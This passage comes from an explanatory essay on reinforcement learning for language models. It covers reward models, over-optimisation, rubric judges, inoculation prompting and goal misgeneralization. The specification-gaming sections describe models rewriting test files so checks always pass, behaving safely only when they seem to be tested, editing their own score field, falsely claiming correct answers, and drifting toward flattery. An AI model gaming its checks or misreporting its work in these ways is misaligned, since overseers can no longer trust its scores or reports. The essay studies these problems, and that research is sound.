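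Gan and Isola then turned random guessing into a training method, RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 random variants of the model, scores each on a small set of problems, and keeps the best, typically 50. Each of these answers every new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. Because there are no repeated updates, a developer with enough computers could test every variant at once. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. But using 50 variants takes 50 times as much compute per answer, and Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting of answers.

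### The same gains without changing the parameters

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then looked for their source. Changing a single block of layers produced much of the improvement. They then left all the parameters alone and changed only the logits, the raw numbers the model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

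Each variant in this version had its own list of random biases, one for every token in the vocabulary. One variant might slightly favour "therefore" and disfavour "perhaps", and it would keep those preferences in every answer. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RandOpt, with a selection of the best variants followed by a vote. Dufour and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One was plain voting, in which the original model samples 50 answers and the most common wins. The other was to average the selected variants' parameters into one model. The results for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

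| Task | Original model | RandOpt | Random logit biases | Plain voting | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 31.9% |

RandOpt had 5,000 variants to choose from here, and the logit method only 1,000. With 5,000 each, the two were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. So varied answers, some selection and a vote can produce the gains without a dense set of expert models around the pretrained parameters. Plain voting was enough on some tasks, though selection mattered more for weaker models. Selection can also favor variants that score well for the wrong reasons. On the chemistry task, the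 logit method got its high accuracy partly by predicting the most common type of reaction more often.

This reply does not refute the measurements of solution density, and Dufour and colleagues say there may still be useful structure near the pretrained parameters. It also has little bearing on whether evolution strategies work, because they produce one model that answers without a vote. The repeated updates matter because averaging the selected variants once barely improved the model on most tasks, as the last column of the table shows. Evolution strategies instead take hundreds of small steps and draw new noise around the updated model each time.

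### How small are the changes made by reinforcement learning?

GRPO moved the parameters far less than evolution strategies did, and many parameters apparently didn't move at all. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters were effectively unchanged. For R1-Zero, the figure was 86%. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

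The changed parameters were spread over nearly all the layers. In two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but let only those parameters change. The new models performed at least as well on average as the fully trained ones, and every parameter was within 0.0001 of its value in the fully trained model. This doesn't save computation by itself, since they needed a full run to find out which parameters to train.

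However, whether a parameter counts as unchanged depends on the precision of the measurement. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. This format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's value, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

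For example, 16-bit values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If each update moves the parameter by 0.000003, the learning rate used for R1-Zero, rounding erases a single update. Training software can keep a more precise 32-bit copy, in which the small changes add up. The 16-bit value would then change after about 20 updates in the same direction.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) directly compares the 16-bit and 32-bit copies of a model with 30 billion parameters. Each time the software sent the updated model to the machines that generate answers, fewer than 1% of the 16-bit values had changed since the previous transfer. Many more of the 32-bit values had changed, so most of this sparsity came from the conversion to 16 bits. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures cover whole training runs, so they aren't comparable with these.

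*The Path Not Taken* (2025) confirms the difference from supervised fine-tuning with a better measurement. Using a test of equality that allows for the spacing of bfloat16 values, it finds 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Learning rates explain at least part of this. Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main influence on how many parameters change, and in their GRPO runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the data more, arguing that a model needs to change less when it trains on answers close to those it already gives than when it must imitate someone else's. Both explanations could be right, and neither implies that the algorithm selects a few important parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

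A small change in the parameters can still make a large difference to behaviour. The GRPO run that moved Hoy and colleagues' model by 1.0 raised its Countdown accuracy from about 20% to 74.5%. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) left the models' original parameters unchanged and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the layer's output for every input. Average accuracy over 17 tasks and 18 models rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the lists held about 40,000 numbers in total. They trained on labelled answers instead of scores, so the result doesn't describe reinforcement learning directly.

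When two possible first tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny parameter change can switch which one is more probable, and the rest of the response then follows from a different beginning. This is one reason the number of changed parameters, or the distance they moved, is a poor guide to how differently the model will behave.

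## Where do the scores come from, and what happens when they are wrong?

Policy gradients and evolution strategies both move the parameters towards whatever scored well. If the evaluator prefers long answers to correct ones, either method will produce long answers. Developers get their scores from people who compare answers, from AI models that judge answers against written criteria, and from programs that check an answer against a known result. All of these evaluators make mistakes, and training tends to produce answers that they wrongly score highly.

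### Human comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human judgments. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. Each judgment took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

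On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made formula, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Atari games were harder, and in one the system never got past the first level. In a racing game, though, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

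People judged less than 1% of what these systems did. A reward model trained to predict the human choices scored the rest. Language models also need automated scoring. One person spending a minute on each of the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training would have needed about 44 years of full-time work.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Evaluators never supply that number, so developers need a rule that connects it to their choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

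P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that evaluators will prefer each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that evaluators will prefer it about 73% of the time, as in the DPO example, and if it is higher by 2, about 88% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change them, and a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

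Training minimises the loss

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

over the recorded comparisons. DPO's loss has the same form, with log-probability ratios in place of r. For a pair with equal rewards, gradient descent pushes the two apart with a strength of 0.5. If the reward model already favours the right answer by 2, the strength is only 0.12, and if it favours the wrong one by 2, it is 0.88. The pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence, including any that the evaluator mislabelled. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

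The formula also assumes that all evaluators judge answers by the same scale of quality. Suppose half the evaluators always prefer a short answer and the other half always prefer a long one. The best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is 0, the same as if every evaluator had tossed a coin. The reward model cannot represent two groups with firm and opposite views.

### AI judges and written principles

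In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced part of the human feedback with judgments by a language model. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model answered such a request, criticised its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

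The second stage used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model judged which was better under a randomly chosen principle. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the training targets. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model. The language model's judgments therefore replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

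Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favours the AI feedback, because the older human labels had rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while the crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. With too much training, the models trained on AI feedback also added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests.

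More recent systems often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 0.7. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers, such as giving medical advice. The judge has to grade every sampled answer at every step, so cost affects which judge is used. The stronger judge in their experiments cost 20 times as much as the one they used for training, so they could afford it only for periodic tests.

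### Programs that check answers

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the judge, as in R1-Zero's training. It is inexpensive to run and scores the same answer the same way every time, and a confident tone doesn't affect the score. But it checks only what its programmer specified. Comparing the final answer with a known one doesn't test the reasoning, and a test suite covers a limited number of inputs.

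Different evaluators tend to fail in different ways. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with checkable rewards mostly exploit explicit rules, while models trained with rubric judges drift towards flattery, self-praise and wordiness. Flattery, self-praise and wordiness are harder to detect because the answers still look like ordinary prose.

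### Scoring the result or the steps

An evaluator can score the final result or each step of the work. The examples so far used outcome rewards, with one score for the whole answer. Pan and colleagues define step rewards as rewards given at the end of each reasoning step, and training maximises their expected sum.

A model can make two errors that cancel out and still reach the right answer. An outcome reward then reinforces the whole solution, including the errors, because it depends only on the final answer. Step rewards can mark the two errors, and can also give credit for the sound steps in a solution that fails only in its last line. But they reinforce whatever steps the evaluator considers good, even if the evaluator is wrong.

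A person, a trained model or a sampling procedure could score each step of a solution. The sampling procedure continues the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This needs no human labels, but a step that often leads to the right answer is not necessarily valid.

Adding up step rewards also lets a model score higher by splitting its work into more steps. If each acceptable step earns 1 point, a proof in ten small steps earns twice as much as the same proof in five larger ones. Developers can average the step scores instead, but then a model can raise its average by adding easy steps. Outcome scoring doesn't have this problem, and in mathematics and programming the outcome is often much easier to check than the reasoning.

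### Why an accurate evaluator can be a slow teacher

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this test is incomplete, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them.

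In the one-parameter example, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B gave a gradient of 0.25. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 rank the answers just as accurately, but the gradient is only 0.0025, so the same learning rate would produce a change a hundred times smaller.

Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't fix a reward model whose scores barely differ among the outputs the policy writes. For example, a reward model might give gibberish 0 and every fluent answer between 0.90 and 0.91. It uses most of the scale, but a policy that only writes fluent answers gets almost the same reward for all of them. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the outputs that the current policy produces. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of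 −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the "ground truth". All the rewards were on a common scale. The table shows four of the seven cases:

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
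|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on outputs from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth with the gaps made smaller | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward in the last row ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, an imperfect reward model improved the policy more than the ground truth did. Across the experiments, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

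A reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The variance of the rewards also depends on the language model being trained, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. This would widen small gaps between rewards, but it would also magnify the evaluator's random errors by the same factor.

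### Over-optimisation

Selecting for high scores favors answers whose scores are too high by chance, as well as answers that are good, which helps explain why true quality can fall while the score is still rising. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point comes from error.

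In this simple case, higher scores still mean higher quality on average, but quality improves less than the scores suggest. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a worse pattern, for example if the evaluator is most mistaken about unusual answers. Training produces such answers, because a policy that has moved far from its starting point writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Christiano and colleagues saw an early example in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

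Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

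The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, so the parameters don't change. The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and both depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is about 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of 1,400, and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

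Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows training to go. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

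√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning starts from a simple selection problem. The best of 10 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Comparisons limit how many answers the reward model can tell apart, so they limit the gain in the same way. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation.

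In the simplest form of this law, squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, raises the ceiling by 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, but for the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so their results don't show that the law holds when training changes the parameters.

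### What happens with rubrics

Over-optimisation can also happen when the scores come from rubrics, which spell out what a good answer should contain. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept climbing, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

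The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score rise while the other falls. A bias that changed with the policy could have this effect, so the researchers also looked at the answers and found that they increasingly followed templates.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still ended 16 points below its peak.

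Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the rejection rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. Before training, the same judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once a policy has been trained against it.

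Some of the wrongly credited answers met only half of a two-part criterion, and others covered the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share rejected unanimously stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and didn't grow.

But using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

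Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Changing the balance of the rubrics would test the explanation directly.

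### Changing the test instead of the answer

Specification gaming means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers often call it reward hacking, though many also use that term for over-optimisation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a simple coding example. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression and save it in solution.py. A second file, test.py, contains a function that checks the expression. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can rewrite the function to return "True" whatever solution.py contains.

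Suppose GRPO samples four answers, of which three are honest but wrong solutions and one rewrites the test. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the answer that rewrites the test gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as a correct solution would have earned in its place. The update makes the model more likely to rewrite the test next time. The model doesn't need to know about the reward or want it for this to happen, though some models might come to pursue it. A developer could close this loophole by making test.py read-only, but would have to notice it first.

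*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, examined four training environments with deliberate loopholes. Pin-Yu Chen, a scientist at IBM, led the work, according to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. In the first environment, a model could score well by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. In the second, copying text raised an automatic quality score. In the third, the model could alter the field that held its score. The fourth rewarded a model for claiming that its answers were correct.

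Models often learned to use these loopholes without being told to. In some cases their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only performance would have missed the problem. Some shortcuts carried over to other tasks in limited ways. Other models also picked up shortcuts through supervised fine-tuning on the first model's outputs. In several cases, shortcuts were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning.

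An earlier abstract of *Capability Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk* said that models "consistently" exploited the loopholes at the expense of correctness or safety, and it called the strategies generalisable skills. The ICML version says "often" and describes the transfer as limited. The study is therefore better evidence that training on flawed environments can teach shortcuts than that each shortcut leads to broad misbehaviour.

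### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Developers can't find every loophole, so some try to limit what a model learns from using one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. When the example answers contained code that passed only the given tests, the training prompts asked for that kind of code. The researchers left this request out when they used the trained model. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the intended skills.

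*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the added request changes what triggers cheating. Training would otherwise link cheating to ordinary coding prompts, but the added request links it to requests for cheating, which users of the finished model would seldom make.

The one-parameter model may also explain part of this. The slope of log p(A) is 1 − p(A), so fine-tuning on answer A pushes with a strength of 0.5 when p(A) is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p(A) is already 0.99. If a prompt already makes the model cheat, training has little left to change. This fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues that the prompts which drew out the behaviour most strongly before training also gave the best protection.

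Their coding example used supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* tried the method with reinforcement learning, adding a note to the training prompts that explained how to override the test. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters used the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training, and almost never after the note was removed. But the models probably learned very little about solving the puzzles from the scores, because nearly every answer passed by overriding the test and so got the same reward.

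Developers have also used the method to train large commercial models. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used it in 2025 against reward hacking in a production training process, and Anthropic has disclosed in its risk reports that it used the method to train both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The same paper cites several results that show the limits of inoculation prompting. In reinforcement learning, it only partly prevents reward hacking. Part of the benefit seems to come from training with a fixed prompt, whatever it says, because the model ties what it learns to that prompt. Sentences that resemble the inoculation prompt can also set off the bad behaviour after training, even when they mean the opposite, so a user who forbids a shortcut in similar words might cause the model to take it.

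## What does it mean to say that training gives an AI incentives?

When a model learns to rewrite test.py instead of solving the puzzle, it is natural to say that training gave it an incentive to cheat. This can mean three different things:

- In the selection sense, the parameter updates make cheating more likely.
- In the motive sense, the model expects cheating to be rewarded and cheats for that reason.
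- In the causal-diagram sense, cheating could raise the score of an ideal agent in that set-up, whether or not any real model has learned to do it.

Each of these can be true without the others, but people arguing about AI often use evidence for one to draw a conclusion about another.

### Selection: what the update makes more likely

Let b be the probability that a model shows some behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Like the average reward J, it depends on the parameters, so it has a gradient too. A training step adds α∇J to the parameters, which changes b by approximately

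Δb ≈ α (∇J · ∇b)

The dot product ∇J · ∇b is the sum, over all parameters, of the two gradients' entries multiplied together. Training favours the behaviour if the dot product is positive and discourages it if it is negative.

In the earlier example, the gradient of the average reward was (2, −0.5, 0). Suppose the gradient of b is (0.3, 0.4, 5). The dot product is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of the behaviour rises by 0.004. The third parameter affects the behaviour most, but the step doesn't change it because the reward doesn't depend on it.

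The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) drops the same terms in a similar derivation, because they are negligible when steps are small. Real updates also contain sampling noise, and optimisers rescale them. To predict the effect of a particular update, we would use the actual parameter change instead of α∇J.

The prompts used to measure b can differ from those used in training. *TraPO* (2025) applies this reasoning to GRPO, where the dot product of two gradients largely determines whether an update on one question makes a given answer to another more or less likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more detailed formula by Ren and Sutherland, in which the neural tangent kernel links the two prompts. This kernel is also a product of gradients, as *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic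 of fine-tuning* (2024) explains. So training on number puzzles could make a model more likely to edit the tests of a payroll program, even if no evaluator ever scored its work on such programs.

High reward doesn't guarantee that training favours a behaviour, either. Suppose a toy model can solve a puzzle, rewrite the test or fail. Solving and rewriting both earn 1 point, and failing earns 0. Each behaviour has its own parameter, and its probability is the exponential of that parameter divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The table gives the dot product for two possible states of the model:

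| Behaviour | Reward | Probability in state 1 | ∇J · ∇b in state 1 | Probability in state 2 | ∇J · ∇b in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle | 1 | 2% | +0.0019 | 2% | −0.0011 |
| Rewrite the test | 1 | 8% | +0.0118 | 90% | +0.0118 |
| Fail | 0 | 90% | −0.0136 | 8% | −0.0106 |

In state 1, rewriting the test gains probability about six times as fast as solving the puzzle, because the model already does it more often. In state 2, solving the puzzle becomes less likely even though it earns full marks, because rewriting the test gains so much probability that both other behaviours lose some. The behaviour that training favours therefore depends on the current model as well as on the scores.

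### Motive: what the model is trying to get

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) offers a test for the motive sense. It calls an agent a reward optimizer if the agent reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. The test depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent could pass it without explicitly representing reward. The motive sense defined above is stricter because it also requires the model to expect the reward.

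A model can have a motive to do something that training selects against. For example, a model that wanted high scores but wrongly believed that its evaluator enjoyed flattery would have a motive to flatter, even though each update made flattery rarer.

### Causal diagrams: what an ideal agent could use

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives using a diagram, without referring to training or to the inside of a model. The diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (here, the reward) and others for relevant facts about the world. Arrows show what influences what. An optimal policy is one that maximizes expected utility.

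They define two new kinds of incentive. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would change the decision. In one example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's grades. Gender doesn't affect grades. If the model is given the school and the gender, the most accurate predictions can depend on race, through the school, but don't have to depend on gender. Removing the school from the model's inputs removes the response incentive on race.

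The other kind is an instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent can change its utility by influencing a variable. The test is to suppose that the variable takes the value another decision would have given it, while the original decision still determines everything else. The incentive is present if this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy. On the diagram, such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility.

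For example, a system that recommends posts can change a user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

This method can reveal a problem before anyone trains a model. But it needs a correct diagram, and it can't show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It also describes optimal policies, while training starts from a particular model and may never reach an optimal policy.

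### One case, three answers

Suppose a coding model has no concept of a grader. Its pretraining text included examples of programmers editing failing tests, often because the tests were wrong. The model has picked up this habit and sometimes rewrites test.py when its solution fails. The evaluator's program runs the altered test and gives full marks.

The training gives the model an incentive to edit the test in the selection sense, because each such update makes the editing more likely. It doesn't give the model an incentive in the motive sense, because a model without a concept of a grader can't act to please one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same distinction between a learned habit of hard-coding answers to faulty tests, which it classes as reward hacking, and motivations to get reward or be selected.

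There is an incentive in the causal-diagram sense, because a path of arrows leads from the model's decision through test.py to the score. But an optimal policy need not cheat. If all the puzzles have solutions, a policy that solves every one scores just as well as one that rewrites every test.

Suppose the developer makes test.py read-only. This removes the path in the diagram, so further training no longer rewards attempts to edit the file. Two models that looked identical before this change might now behave differently. A model with only the old habit might keep trying to edit the file for a while, but a model that wanted the score would have reason to look for another loophole.

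### Turner's argument

Turner argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce a model whose main goal is reward. His first premise is that reward affects the model only through the update, which is true of the policy-gradient methods described earlier.

The next premise is that an update's effect depends on what the network was computing when it acted. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button to train an AI to put trash in a bin. While the AI works, its network is presumably processing information about trash and bins, so the update strengthens rules such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of the AI's view.

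Turner originally put this more strongly, writing that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim. It fails, for example, when a parameter is 0 and the number it multiplies is 1. The parameter contributes nothing to the output, but raising it would change the output, so the gradient can still change it. Training can therefore create a connection that played no part in the rewarded action, although it needs an existing signal to connect.

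Turner then argues that this process need not create thoughts about reward. If the AI always worked in a blue room, reward would always coincide with blue walls, but we wouldn't assume that the AI would come to care about them. He accepts that if an agent already acts because it expects reward, training can strengthen that way of thinking. This makes the premise weaker for language models, which learn about tests and graders in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. According to the essay, Turner had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining, but he has since conceded that it matters.

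He also considers an AI that comes to understand what the button does. If the AI already cares about putting trash away, it can predict that pressing the button would teach it to press the button again and to care less about trash, so it has a reason not to press it. This argument holds only if the AI acquires its goal before it understands how training changes it.

Finally, Turner discusses theorems showing that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These guarantees don't apply to real agents because they depend on very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. If they did apply, the agent would always eventually learn to go to a large enough reward, even one on the other side of the world.

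Turner acknowledges that capable agents may have weaker, secondary goals related to reward. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't use a model of the world to plan ahead.

### Breeding dogs

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes much the same argument by contrasting two pictures of dog training. In the familiar one, a dog sits because it wants a biscuit. The essay's author, Ringer, suggests that we instead imagine asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest. Over generations, the dogs become more likely to sit, although none of them ever gets a biscuit.

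The dog-breeding analogy explains how a behaviour can spread without a motive, but it describes gradient descent poorly. A breeder needs to know only which dogs sat, whereas gradient descent works on one model and calculates how each parameter affects the probability of the answers the model gave. A closer analogy would be examining one dog's brain and adjusting every connection slightly. Evolution strategies fit the breeding analogy better, although none of their variants survives to reproduce.

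A breeder selects among whole dogs, so the ones chosen are at least the best of those available. Gradient descent makes only local changes, so the result may not be better than a very different model that it never tried. But Ringer's main point still holds, because neither selection nor gradient descent requires the model to want its score.

Ringer's further claim that a learned goal obviously won't be to get more reward doesn't follow from the fact that the model never sees the reward. Students who never receive their exam marks can still write what they think the examiner wants, and a model that has learned about graders from text could do something similar.

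Elsewhere the essay distinguishes more carefully between cases where people mistakenly reward bad behaviour and cases where training gives a model its own goal that happens to correlate with reward. Deception could arise in both cases, but the model deceives to achieve something only in the second.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed how little a reward can reveal about a learned goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

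The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the scores did not favor the intended goal. The reward itself was correct, unlike the faulty tests and rubrics discussed earlier.

Langosco and colleagues tested a third possible goal, reaching the wall at the end, by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so "go right" described its behaviour better. The critic, the second network that PPO uses to estimate reward, predicted the most reward when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The two networks had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, although they were trained together on the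 same rewards.

Other games gave similar results. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

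Counting successes alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right wasn't looking for the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of obstacles.

"Goal" here summarises behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for when the word is justified. They compare how probable the behaviour would be for an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be for a system that merely follows a rule. In a small grid world, an agent that always went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical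 in large environments.

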